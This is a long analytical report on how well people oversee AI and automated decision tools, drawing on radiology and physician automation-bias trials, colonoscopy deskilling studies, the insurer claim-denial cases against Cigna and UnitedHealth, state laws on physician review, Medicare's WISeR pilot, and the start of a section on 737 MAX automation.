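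Another Swedish trial, ScreenTrustCAD, offers some evidence of how radiologists treat AI findings in practice. Two radiologists and an AI system each read the mammograms of 54,991 women, and radiologists then decided in a consensus discussion whom to recall. AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* reports that they recalled 14.2% of the women whom only one radiologist had flagged, but 4.6% of those whom only the AI had flagged. Among the women recalled, cancer was present in 3.4% of those flagged by one radiologist and 22% of those flagged by the AI.

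For every 200 women flagged, the discussion led to about two cancers being found among the AI's cases and one among the single radiologist's, even though the radiologists recalled far fewer of the AI's cases. They may have been too sceptical of the AI. The researchers point out that the AI may also have flagged signs less obvious to a human eye. Only later diagnoses among the women who were not recalled can show how many cancers the radiologists dismissed.

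### Radiologists who see wrong suggestions

Researchers can test whether radiologists catch AI errors only if they know which suggestions are wrong, so Dratsch, Chen and colleagues made up the suggestions themselves in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023). They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious the images look, and showed them a rating for each one that supposedly came from an AI system. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

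| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got more than half of the ratings wrong when the suggestion was wrong. The radiologists saw a suggestion with every image, so the experiment does not show how they would have rated the same 12 mammograms without one. Some of those images may have been difficult.

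In *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), ten readers from the British screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms without AI and again six weeks later with a commercial AI system. The researchers chose many cases that the system had actually got wrong, including 14 cancers it had missed. For these cancers, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. Eye tracking showed that the readers fixed their gaze on fewer points per second when the software had marked nothing.

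The readers coped better with false alarms. Among healthy women's images that the software had wrongly marked, the share they cleared rose from 21% to 39%. Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, notes that the readers had little experience of working with AI, so practice might change the result, and that they used only one company's product. The readings with AI also always came second.

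These findings are compatible with MASAI. Suppose software misses 15 of 100 cancers. At the rates Taib and colleagues measured, radiologists would find about 11 of those 15 without AI and 6 with it, a loss of 5. They would still find more cancers overall with AI if it helped them find more than 5 extra among the other 85. This is plausible because AI also directs attention to the right places. In an experiment described by the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), 12 radiologists were more accurate with AI support and spent more time on the areas that contained tumours.

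Experience seems to protect radiologists better against false alarms than against misses. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers checked brain scans for aneurysms, bulges in an artery that can burst. When the software marked a harmless feature, the share of scans that inexperienced readers rated as normal fell from 63% to 23%. Very experienced readers rated 63% as normal either way. Experts can recognize that a marked feature is harmless, but their expertise is less useful in parts of the image they hardly look at.

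Developers could respond by lowering the software's threshold, so that it misses fewer cancers but gives radiologists more false alarms to reject. Taib and colleagues recommend reducing misses but warn against adding marks. Median reading time rose from 25 seconds for images without marks to 34 seconds for those with four or more, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. Too many marks would also cause the same alert fatigue as on the sepsis wards.

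All of these experiments contain far more AI errors than ordinary practice does, so they are a poor guide to how many patients are harmed. A randomized trial in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) comes closer to normal conditions. Pathologists made 5,264 diagnoses with AI assistance, and the AI was wrong in 120 of them. In 12 cases, or 0.2% of the total, a pathologist made the diagnosis worse by adopting the AI's error. That is one in ten of the AI's errors, which is not negligible but is much lower than the rate in the mammography experiments.

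### Physicians who get faulty advice from a language model

Large language models present a different problem because they give reasons in fluent prose. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomized trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. The 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half received the original recommendations, while the other half received a version in which the researchers had inserted serious errors into three of the six recommendations.

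Physicians offered the original advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those offered the faulty advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points, with a margin of error from 8 to 20. Each score is an average over six cases, and the faulty advice contained errors on three of them. If the advice on the other three was equally useful to both groups, the errors lowered scores by about 28 points per affected case. Using the advice was optional, but about 70% of the physicians did so, according to NEJM Clinician.

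Twenty hours of training therefore did not fully protect these physicians from AI errors. The training may still have helped, but the trial had no untrained group for comparison.

A later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested a remedy with 72 physicians who had also trained in AI. All could consult ChatGPT-5.1 on six cases, three of which contained deliberate errors. One group also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic-light rating for each recommendation. This group scored 7.6 points higher, though the true gain could be anywhere from 1.4 to 13.9 points.

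The traffic light averaged ratings from three other language models, so the physicians relied on AI to warn them about another AI's errors. This works well for errors that researchers plant in otherwise sound advice, because a different model can easily notice them. It may work less well for mistakes that several models share, just as a second AI tool would repeat the floor beam calculation with the same wrong load.

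### Whether explanations help

Results so far are mixed on whether physicians accept fewer wrong answers from AI when they see an explanation of where the answers come from. In an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues (2023), clinicians judged written cases with help from an AI system, and some received systematically biased recommendations. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), these recommendations made their diagnoses less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the harm. The same paper cites work by Umerenkov and colleagues, who found that explanations made physicians more likely to agree with a diagnosis even though the explanations contained errors.

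Explanations may also add little when the AI is useful. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* reviews an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% when they saw the AI's prediction. Adding a map of the areas that had influenced the prediction raised accuracy to 88.5%, but this further gain was not statistically significant.

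A study from Milan is more encouraging. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports that Pesapane and colleagues asked six breast radiologists to read 200 mammograms, first without AI, then with AI ratings, and finally with both ratings and heatmaps (coloured overlays that show which areas influenced the AI). The researchers had secretly shifted 30% of the ratings by one category. When the radiologists saw a shifted rating before making up their minds, they followed it in 36.1% of cases without a heatmap and 17.8% with one. But they saw the heatmaps only on their third reading of the same images, so familiarity may explain part of the improvement. A heatmap also cannot help radiologists find a tumour that the software missed entirely if it does not highlight the right area.

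Language models can cite sources to explain their answers. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, studied the effect of such citations on 46 physicians working in dermatology. The physicians answered 16 questions each. After each answer, they saw an AI system's answer with its citations, judged whether the citations supported it, and could change their own answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 correct ones. The table shows how their behaviour varied with their judgement of the citations.

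| | At least one citation seemed to support the AI | No citation seemed to support it |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, AI right: physician adopted the AI's answer | 77% (93 of 121) | 34% (17 of 50) |
| Physician right, AI wrong: physician kept their own answer | 35% (8 of 23) | 92% (23 of 25) |

Checking the citations was sensible, because the AI was right far more often when they supported its answer. But when a citation appeared to support a wrong answer, about two in three physicians who had been right switched to the AI's answer, though there were few such cases. The researchers also did not assign good and bad citations at random, so physicians who already leaned towards the AI's answer may have judged its sources more generously.

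These experiments also cast doubt on the popular advice that radiologists should form their own view before opening the AI's output, which Pesapane recommends as a safeguard in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* In his own study, radiologists who had already read the image still switched to the AI's wrong rating in 33.9% of cases, only slightly less often than the 36.1% when they saw the AI's rating first. The physicians in the dermatology study also answered first, and gave up a correct answer about as often. Reading first at least leaves a record of the original opinion, which a department can use to find out how often its staff change their minds for the worse.

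### When the AI does better alone

Adding a person to an AI system can lower accuracy as well as raise it. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known example, a randomized trial with physicians in family, internal and emergency medicine. Access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve their diagnostic reasoning compared with conventional resources. GPT-4 alone reached a median score of 92%, against 76% for the physicians who used it, according to the medical reference service epocrates.

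In later trials, AI helped physicians more, but the results did not show that physicians had become better at supervising it. *AI Consilium* summarizes two of these trials. In 2025, Goh and colleagues found that physicians with GPT-4 managed patients' care better than physicians without it, though they took longer and did not necessarily outperform GPT-4 alone. In 2026, Everett and colleagues compared an AI that gave its opinion before the physician with one that gave it afterwards. Both improved diagnoses, but neither was clearly better than the AI alone.

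The dermatology study suggests the same. The AI correctly answered 168 (87.5%) of the 192 questions for which three physicians rated the citations. The physicians who had seen its answers scored 82.6% across the whole study, which included some other questions.

A physician who reviews an AI system's answers can make the results worse even if she catches half of its errors. Suppose the system gets 90 of 100 cases right, and she corrects 5 of its 10 errors but also overturns one in 15 of its correct answers. She then gets 6 cases wrong that the AI had right, and the patients would have been better off without her review. It becomes harder for her to help as the AI improves. If the system gets 98 of 100 cases right, catching half the errors corrects only one case, and overturning a single correct answer cancels that benefit.

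Physicians sometimes overturn correct AI answers. An essay described in Medical Economics attributes poor teamwork between physicians and AI partly to algorithm aversion, the tendency to distrust a machine's advice even after hearing that it is more accurate. About 75% of studies on the subject have found this aversion, and it is strongest among highly trained experts. The same person can show both algorithm aversion and its opposite, automation bias, by dismissing an unfamiliar correct answer in one case and accepting a fluent wrong one in the next.

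A meta-analysis of 106 experiments, which epocrates also reports, found that combining humans with AI improved results when the humans were better than the model and worsened them when the model was better. This does not mean that physicians should leave diagnosis to AI, because in the trials with written cases, someone had already examined the patient, chosen the relevant facts and written them down. A physician doing this work may notice that a patient is confused or that a test result belongs to someone else, which scores on written questions don't measure.

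### Whether skills decline

Overseers can catch errors only while they can still do the work themselves, and routine use of AI might gradually weaken that ability. The most widely discussed evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a physician examines the bowel with a camera and removes growths called adenomas before they can turn into cancer.

Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI to mark possible growths on the screen during colonoscopies. Physicians continued to do some examinations without it. The researchers compared 795 unassisted examinations from the three months before the AI was introduced with 648 from the three months after (Zhou, 2025, *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*). Physicians found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of the earlier examinations and 22.4% of the later ones. Each of the 19 physicians had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

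The finding drew several objections. The patients seen before and after the AI was introduced differed somewhat. The researchers adjusted for this, but Zhou thinks other differences probably remained. She also notes that the study did not report how long the physicians spent inspecting the bowel. Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, points out that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after the AI was introduced, so the physicians may have been busier or more tired. He also doubts that physicians with 27 years of experience could lose a skill in three months. They may just have changed their habits. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, hardly changed.

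*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 physicians in Norway through 5,013 examinations. Each physician worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table gives the share of examinations in which they found at least one growth of 5 mm or more.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
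| 7 less experienced physicians | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced physicians | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group did significantly worse after losing the AI than before getting it. Some of the less experienced physicians did few examinations in the last phase, so a modest change could have gone undetected. A decline as large as the Polish one is unlikely for the experienced group, although the two studies counted different growths.

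The studies also tested different situations, as the Polish physicians alternated between working with and without AI, while the Norwegians had stopped using it altogether. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may fade once the AI is gone. That would reassure a hospital that gives up its software more than one whose software fails for a day, because staff would then have to work unaided at short notice, in much the same position as the Polish physicians.

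Trainees may even benefit from learning with AI. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) found in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* that physicians who learned colonoscopy with AI later performed better on quality measures than those who learned without it. Their retrospective study included only six physicians, too few to settle the question.

### Two readings of the evidence

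One reading is that human review is a weak safeguard. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) warns that human-in-the-loop arrangements depend on people reviewing AI output effectively and consistently, which they do not always do. On this view, a hospital that relies on physicians to catch software mistakes may be less protected than it thinks, and improving the software would save more patients than requiring another human sign-off.

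The other reading is that people and AI do very well together if the work is divided sensibly. The best evidence for this is MASAI, a randomised Swedish trial. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports two more results that support it. In a German study of 463,094 women, radiologists who used AI found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it, and recalled no more women. In Denmark's programme, detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000 after AI was introduced, while false alarms fell by about a third. Neither the German study nor the Danish programme assigned women at random, so both are weaker evidence than MASAI.

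*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that in the ScreenTrustCAD trial, AI alone found 98% as many cancers as two radiologists, and AI with one radiologist found 104% as many. The margins of error overlap, so the radiologist may have contributed little to finding cancers. But radiologists also decided which of the flagged women to recall, and without them many more healthy women would have had to come back for tests.

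The two interpretations conflict less than they seem to because they concern different tasks. In the error-catching experiments, one person judges an answer that is already on the screen, and people do this poorly. In ScreenTrustCAD, the radiologists read the images without seeing the AI's result, and disagreements went to a consensus discussion. A radiologist in the Milan study could quietly drop her first opinion when the AI disagreed. In ScreenTrustCAD, her colleagues would have learned of her suspicion whatever the software found, and an independent opinion protects patients best when the person who holds it cannot withdraw it on her own.

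As Sterz and colleagues noted, accountability can make overseers more careful or discourage them from overriding the system. A department that asks for reasons only when someone overrides the software encourages agreement, whereas one that also reviews cases in which people accepted a wrong answer does not. (How jurors see such decisions is a matter for the section on liability.)

Independent reading uses the radiologists' time that AI was supposed to save. MASAI saved that time by giving most women a single reader, and relied on the software to choose which ones. A hospital that buys software for chest X-rays may have one physician per image and no consensus conference, so it cannot assume its results will resemble Sweden's. Clauser, a radiologist who wrote an editorial on the study by Taib and colleagues, recommends regular local tests for mammography software too. Hall quotes her warning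 that even experienced radiologists who are used to software that works well may overlook a change in its performance after an update to the software or the X-ray machine.

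## AI and algorithms in insurers' decisions to refuse medical care

When a US health insurer uses software to decide whether to pay for care, the physician who signs the refusal works for the insurer, has never met the patient and might not open the patient's file. A radiologist who checks screening software, by contrast, has the patient's images in front of her.

Health insurers pay only for care they consider medically necessary, and they can check this at three points. In prior authorization, the insurer decides before treatment whether it will pay. In a continued-stay review, it decides whether to keep paying for a patient who is already in a facility. In a retrospective review, it decides after treatment, when the bill arrives. Depending on the timing, a wrong refusal can keep patients from starting treatment, cut it short or leave them with the bill.

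Many states require an insurer's physician, usually called a medical director, to review a claim before the insurer refuses it on medical grounds. A clerk can see that a policy excludes cosmetic surgery, but whether someone needs a blood test depends on their symptoms and history. Regulators told ProPublica, a non-profit news organization, that they expect medical directors to examine the patient's records and use their expertise. The medical director's signature also identifies someone who can be asked to explain the refusal.

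### Cigna's batch denials

In 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis", a system at the insurer Cigna. The company keeps a list of tests and the diagnoses for which it considers each test necessary. If the codes on a bill match the list, the system pays. Otherwise it sends the claim to a medical director for refusal.

In one case, Cigna refused to pay for a $350 blood test for Nick van Terheyden, a physician with bone pain whose own doctor suspected a vitamin D deficiency. The test confirmed the deficiency, but Cigna said the test was not "medically necessary". When van Terheyden appealed, a second Cigna physician upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier deficiency, though one would have been hard to document without a test. An outside reviewer overturned the decision seven months after the test.

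According to internal documents, Cigna's physicians refused more than 300,000 claims in this way over two months in 2022, and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each. The total review time was therefore about

300,000 × 1.2 seconds = 360,000 seconds = 100 hours

At five minutes per claim, the same refusals would have taken 25,000 hours, or two months of full-time work for almost 80 physicians. One medical director refused 121,000 claims in two months, which would take about 40 hours at the average speed. A former Cigna doctor described working faster, at 50 claims in 10 seconds, or 0.2 seconds each.

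Cigna called the report "biased and incomplete". According to Becker’s *Cigna hits back on ProPublica report ‘riddled with factual errors’*, the company says that a physician reviews each unmatched claim individually and receives no more than 50 at a time. At 1.2 seconds per claim, a batch of 50 takes one minute. Cigna has not published a longer average review time.

The Cigna Group's *The Facts about Cigna Healthcare's Claims Review Process* adds that PxDx covers only about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, that patients have already received the care, and that those who used a provider in Cigna's network should not get a bill. It also says the system automatically pays 94% of the claims it checks. If the 300,000 refusals were the other 6%, the system checked about 5 million claims in those two months and paid 4.7 million of them without delay. Prompt payment benefits physicians, but it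 does not show how carefully anyone reviewed the refused claims.

The system's savings depended on quick reviews. In 2014 Cigna considered adding a nerve test to the list, and estimated that this would lead it to refuse 17,800 claims a year and save about $2.4 million. Former executives told ProPublica that processing a refusal in the usual way, with a nurse and a medical director, can cost a few hundred dollars. Even at $200 each, reviewing those claims that way would have cost about $3.6 million, more than the estimated savings. Cigna added the test, and it expected only 5% of people to appeal a PxDx refusal.

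Patients have sued Cigna over PxDx in California and Connecticut. In August 2026, the parties in the California case were still exchanging evidence, and Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages, according to their *Joint Stipulation* (2026).

### UnitedHealth and predicted lengths of stay

The second case concerns Medicare Advantage, in which private insurers provide the benefits of Medicare, the US public insurance programme mainly for people over 65. In *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, Potter (2026), a former Cigna executive who is now a critic of the insurance industry, describes what happened to Gene Lokken, who broke his leg and ankle in 2022 at the age of 91. UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation and then stopped, and his family paid for nearly a year of care until he died.

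Lokken's estate and other patients or their families sued UnitedHealth in November 2023. They allege that it handed its review of claims to an AI tool called nH Predict, which compares a patient with a database of about six million others and estimates how long they will need care. The tool belongs to naviHealth, a UnitedHealth subsidiary that manages care after a hospital stay.

The company denies this. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) says that its roughly 2,000 care coordinators, such as nurses and physical therapists, can approve care but cannot refuse it. It says that if coordinators are unsure whether a patient still qualifies, they refer the case to one of about 122 medical directors, who reviews the patient's clinical information and decides without relying on nH Predict. The company says the tool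 helps staff and families plan for discharge, for example by arranging care at home.

The same filing acknowledges that coordinators also use nH Predict to help decide when to review whether a stay is still necessary, although it says they make the final choice. The tool can therefore affect who is refused coverage even if it never issues a refusal. If it predicts a 17-day stay, a patient may be reviewed on day 17 instead of day 25, and only a patient under review can lose coverage. The medical director might judge each case carefully without ever learning why it came up for review that day.

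Journalists often report that nH Predict has a "90% error rate". The figure comes from the complaint, which alleges that patients won about 90% of appeals but that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. For every 100,000 refusals, that would mean 200 appeals and 180 reversals. The other 99,800 refusals were never tested, and people with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the figure cannot be treated as the error rate for all refusals. It also describes the company's decisions, and the parties dispute whether nH Predict made them. Even so, a 90% reversal rate on appeal needs an explanation. Potter gives less extreme figures for prior authorization across Medicare Advantage in 2023, when patients or providers appealed about 12% of refusals and won more than 80% of those appeals.

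### The lawsuit in late 2026

In February 2025 the judge dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. Two contract claims survived, and the remaining question is whether UnitedHealth kept the promise it made in its policy documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions.

In March, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026) required UnitedHealth to hand over documents on the goals of nH Predict, including whether the company designed it to replace physicians' decisions, on the savings it expected, on how it evaluated and paid staff, and on the work of its internal AI Review Board. UnitedHealth does not have to hand over the source code or underlying data. The court cited a Senate investigation that found UnitedHealth's refusal rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled once it began using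 naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. The timing fits the plaintiffs' account, but naviHealth brought new staff and procedures as well as an algorithm, and any of these could have raised the rate.

In *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026), the plaintiffs argue that members overpaid for insurance because they did not get the promised review process. On 1 September the court let UnitedHealth add a defence based on the filed-rate doctrine, which limits lawsuits over prices that a regulator has approved. It also gave the plaintiffs until 14 October to disclose their experts (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, *Minute Entry*, 2026). On 4 September UnitedHealth again denied the main allegations and noted that the court had not certified the case as a class action (UnitedHealth Group, *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint*,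 2026). No court has yet decided whether nH Predict replaced physicians. Humana, which also used naviHealth, faces a similar suit.

### Which of these tools are AI

PxDx is a lookup table. It compares one code with a list that people wrote, and does not learn from data. Cigna says it involves no "algorithms, artificial intelligence, or machine learning". Cigna can fairly say that PxDx does not involve artificial intelligence or machine learning, but a fixed procedure for sorting claims is an algorithm in the ordinary sense of the word.

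nH Predict bases its estimates on the records of past patients, which brings it much closer to machine learning. UnitedHealth calls it "data-driven" and the plaintiffs call it AI. The two tools can fail in different ways. Anyone with Cigna's list can see why the system rejected a vitamin D test, and a physician can challenge the rule. A prediction of 17 days may be right for the average patient of that age with that fracture and wrong for one who lives alone up two flights of stairs, and the number itself does not reveal which details the tool considered.

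A simple tool does not need less oversight, though. The case with the clearest evidence of nominal oversight is the one without machine learning.

### What the overseers had and what they lacked

The evidence on the overseers' time, information, authority and incentives varies in strength, and much of it comes from one side.

| | Cigna's medical directors | UnitedHealth's coordinators and medical directors |
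|---|---|---|
| Time | 1.2 seconds per refusal, according to documents seen by ProPublica | Not established |
| Information | No patient file, according to former Cigna doctors; Cigna calls this incorrect | The patient's clinical information, according to UnitedHealth Group |
| Authority | A physician had to sign, so the power to refuse was formally theirs | Only medical directors can refuse; coordinators can extend a stay but risked discipline for missing a target, according to Potter |
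| Incentives | Monthly scorecards of cases handled, according to ProPublica; The Cigna Group says physicians have no incentive to refuse | A target to keep stays close to the prediction, according to STAT; the company denies the plaintiffs' allegations |

If the documents and the former employees are right, Cigna's physicians had the authority to stop a refusal but not the time or information to know when they should. More authority would not have helped them. More time alone would not have helped either, because a physician cannot learn from a code that the patient's bones hurt.

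The scorecards recorded how many cases each physician cleared, which is weaker evidence of pressure to refuse care than a bonus for refusals would be. But if the company measures only speed, a physician who opens a file falls behind her colleagues. Cigna argues that the savings go to its clients, mainly employers, not to its own profits. Alan Muney, the former executive whose team created the system, told ProPublica that it had "undoubtedly saved billions of dollars" and said he was certain it had helped the company's bottom line.

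The dispute at UnitedHealth is about authority and incentives. InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge* says that STAT, a health news outlet, reported that managers set a goal of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the days the algorithm projected. For a predicted stay of 20 days, 1% is less than five hours. A coordinator could not have met the target while allowing even one extra day if managers applied it to each patient. If they applied it to the average of many patients, she could have kept one patient for two more days and sent another home two days early. The documents the court has ordered UnitedHealth to produce may show how managers applied the target.

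The most useful number, the share of cases sent to physicians for refusal that they approve instead, is missing in both cases. If physicians approve a fair share, their review makes a difference, but if they approve almost none, either the software is nearly perfect or nobody is really checking it. ProPublica could not establish how many PxDx-flagged claims Cigna's physicians approved.

### Whether a fast signature satisfies the law

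California's SB 1120, the Physicians Make Decisions Act, took effect in January 2025. State law already reserved refusals on medical grounds for licensed physicians and other competent professionals. Plainstamp's *California SB 1120* explains that the Act extends this rule to reviews that use an "algorithm, or other software tool". An insurer therefore cannot avoid the rule by arguing that its software is not AI. Fenwick's *California’s SB 1120 Regulates AI in Health Plan Utilization Review* notes that the Act appears to cover retrospective reviews, which would include a system like PxDx, and that it imposes disclosure and audit duties.

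According to the California State Senate page of the bill's author, a refusal must come from "a licensed physician or other health care provider" who is competent to judge the clinical issues in the case. The Act also requires that person to decide by "reviewing and considering" the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's clinical history and individual circumstances. A physician who signs 50 refusals a minute, or one every 1.2 seconds, could meet the first requirement but would breach the second unless she had studied the files beforehand.

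A slower review is harder to judge. Reading a file for 20 seconds might be enough for a physician to find the words "bone pain" and approve a vitamin D test, but not to decide whether a man of 91 can manage at home with a broken leg. The Act sets no minimum time, which is sensible because cases differ so much, but a regulator therefore has to find out what the physician looked at. Software can record when she opened a file, which pages she viewed and when she signed, and without such records the regulator cannot tell a careful refusal from a careless one.

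Older rules may lead to the same result. California's former insurance commissioner, Dave Jones, found it hard to imagine that a review lasting seconds would meet the state's existing standard of a "thorough, fair and objective investigation". Maryland's insurance regulator told ProPublica that a medical director who was "truly rubber-stamping" the software's output would find it difficult to comply with state law.

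Other states have since passed similar laws. Arizona's House Bill 2175, in force since mid-2026, requires a medical director to review each medical refusal individually, exercise independent medical judgement and not rely solely on someone else's recommendation. Texas went further in 2025 with Senate Bill 815, which bars automated systems from making a refusal, even in part. An insurer in Texas could still argue that its software only chose which cases a physician should see, as UnitedHealth's coordinators do when they set review dates.

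State laws also leave out many patients. Federal law largely exempts employers from them if they pay their workers' medical claims themselves and hire an insurer only to administer the plan. Medicare Advantage plans have their own federal rules, which since 2024 have required them to base decisions about medical necessity on the individual patient's history, physicians' recommendations and clinical notes. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, explained in February 2024 that a plan may use an algorithm to predict a length of stay but may not end coverage based on that prediction alone.

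If followed, the process UnitedHealth describes would satisfy this rule. The lawsuit will not directly test whether the company complied, because the same federal law that sets the rule also blocked most of the patients' claims. The patients have to rely on the company's promise about physicians, and enforcing the rule is up to CMS.

### What physicians and insurers want

In June 2026 the American Medical Association (AMA), the largest US physicians' organization, adopted a policy against replacing a physician's review of coverage with autonomous or semi-autonomous AI. The AMA wants insurers to disclose the clinical logic, data sources and guidelines behind a refusal. It also wants regular audits of AI review tools, including a comprehensive review every year and an extra audit whenever the model, its training data or the clinical guidelines change significantly.

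Henry writes in *AMA adds more to its game plan to fix prior authorization* that the AMA's policy also calls for reviewers to give their full name, specialty and national identification number, and to hold a licence in the patient's state so that its medical board can discipline them. For refusals that involve AI, the policy calls for the reviewer to practise in the same specialty as the treating physician and have no incentive to refuse.

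Some of these demands would have changed little at Cigna. Van Terheyden's refusal letter already carried the name of a medical director. If he had asked whether a qualified physician had reviewed the decision, the company could have answered yes. An audit would have revealed more if the auditors had examined the software's accuracy, the time spent on each case and the number of refusals that physicians overturned. The AMA does want technical standards to make clear whether a human reviewed the decision.

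In an AMA survey, 61% of physicians were concerned that AI was increasing refusals of prior authorization, according to Physicians Practice's *AMA adopts new policies to keep AI under physician oversight* (2026). This figure does not show how often AI causes a refusal. Physicians see what happens to the patients, but they also have a financial interest in these decisions because insurers can refuse to pay their bills.

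Insurers argue that somebody has to control costs. UnitedHealth Group points out that Congress created Medicare's private plans partly to reduce spending, and that CMS considers such reviews important for limiting inappropriate care. Muney argued that manual review of every refusal would require many more medical directors and raise the cost of medicine. Some refused care has no value for the patient. Cigna cites research finding that vitamin D tests do not improve treatment for people without a relevant diagnosis. It also compares PxDx to Medicare's automatic rejection of wrongly coded bills, although ProPublica notes that Medicare's system does not reject claims on medical grounds.

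These are good reasons to automate approvals. If software wrongly approves a $350 test, the insurer loses $350 and can correct the rule. But if it wrongly refuses the test, the patient has to notice, understand the reason and appeal, and Cigna expected only 1 in 20 patients to appeal. Insurers could let software approve everything it can, as Cigna's system did, and have their physicians spend their time on the remaining cases.

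### Early results from the WISeR pilot

Traditional Medicare, which the government runs itself, has rarely used prior authorization. It required fewer than 400,000 reviews in 2023, compared with nearly 50 million in Medicare Advantage. In January 2026 CMS began testing wider use of prior authorization with the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. Under the model, technology companies use AI to help review requests for selected services, such as skin substitutes for treating wounds.

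Licensed clinicians must finalize any refusal in the pilot, according to Bloomberg Government's *Medicare AI Pilot Program’s Lack of Details Worries Critics*. Each company in the pilot runs its own proprietary algorithm, so a request that succeeds in Ohio might fail in Texas. CMS and one of the companies, Humata, declined to disclose how Humata's algorithm works or what financial terms it had negotiated. CMS pays the companies a share of the spending they avert, which gives them a reason to refuse. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) notes that Medicare auditors who worked for contingency fees once caused a large backlog of appeals. Providers in the pilot can appeal only after performing the service and submitting a claim, so they risk not being paid.

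The first figures come from Texas. Georgetown CHIR's *CMS’s WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination* cites a Washington Post report that about 62% of requests received approval at first, and 84% after a physician had reviewed those that did not. For every 100 requests, that means:

| | Requests |
|---|---|
| Approved at first | 62 |
| Approved after a physician's review | 22 |
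| Still refused | 16 |

Physicians therefore approved 22 of the 38 requests (58%) that had failed at first. This suggests that the review in Texas was more than a formality; the Cigna case lacks a comparable figure. In the physicians' judgement, most of the requests that the first screening held up deserved approval, though some of the 22 may have failed at first only because a document was missing.

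The figures cover a short period in one state. The final approval rate was lower than in Medicare Advantage, where it often exceeds 90%, but the two rates cover different services, and CMS chose the pilot's services because it suspected waste in them. It is not known whether the 16 refusals were right. Hospitals have told Congress that patients are waiting longer for care, according to BHM Healthcare Solutions' *Early WISeR Model Data Shows Rising Delays in Medicare Prior Authorization*.

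In *EXAMINING THE POTENTIAL IMPACT OF MEDICARE'S NEW WISER MODEL*, reprinted by InsuranceNewsNet, the health policy organization KFF expects modest savings in the first year because few patients use these services. Skin substitutes account for most of the spending on these services, and that spending has grown largely because of higher prices, which prior authorization does not control. The pilot also faces a lawsuit, a possible repeal by Congress and a bill that would ban prior authorization pilots of this kind in traditional Medicare.

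## How aviation regulators divide authority between people and AI

Aviation regulators try to settle the human role before an aircraft enters service, whereas a regulator who suspects an insurer of careless refusals has to find out afterwards what the physician looked at. A manufacturer may not deliver a new type of airliner until an authority such as the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies the design as safe. For any failure that would be dangerous, the manufacturer has to show that the aircraft can cope or that the pilots will notice and respond in time. By accepting this evidence, the authority also accepts a division of work between the machine and the pilots. The certified design of the Boeing 737 MAX left pilots some work that they did not know about.

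### What the 737 MAX pilots lacked

Lion Air Flight 610 crashed off Indonesia in October 2018, and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed near Addis Ababa in March 2019. The accidents killed 346 people. On both flights, a function called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) repeatedly pushed the nose down because one sensor gave a false reading. MCAS was conventional automation, not AI, and followed fixed rules that engineers had written.

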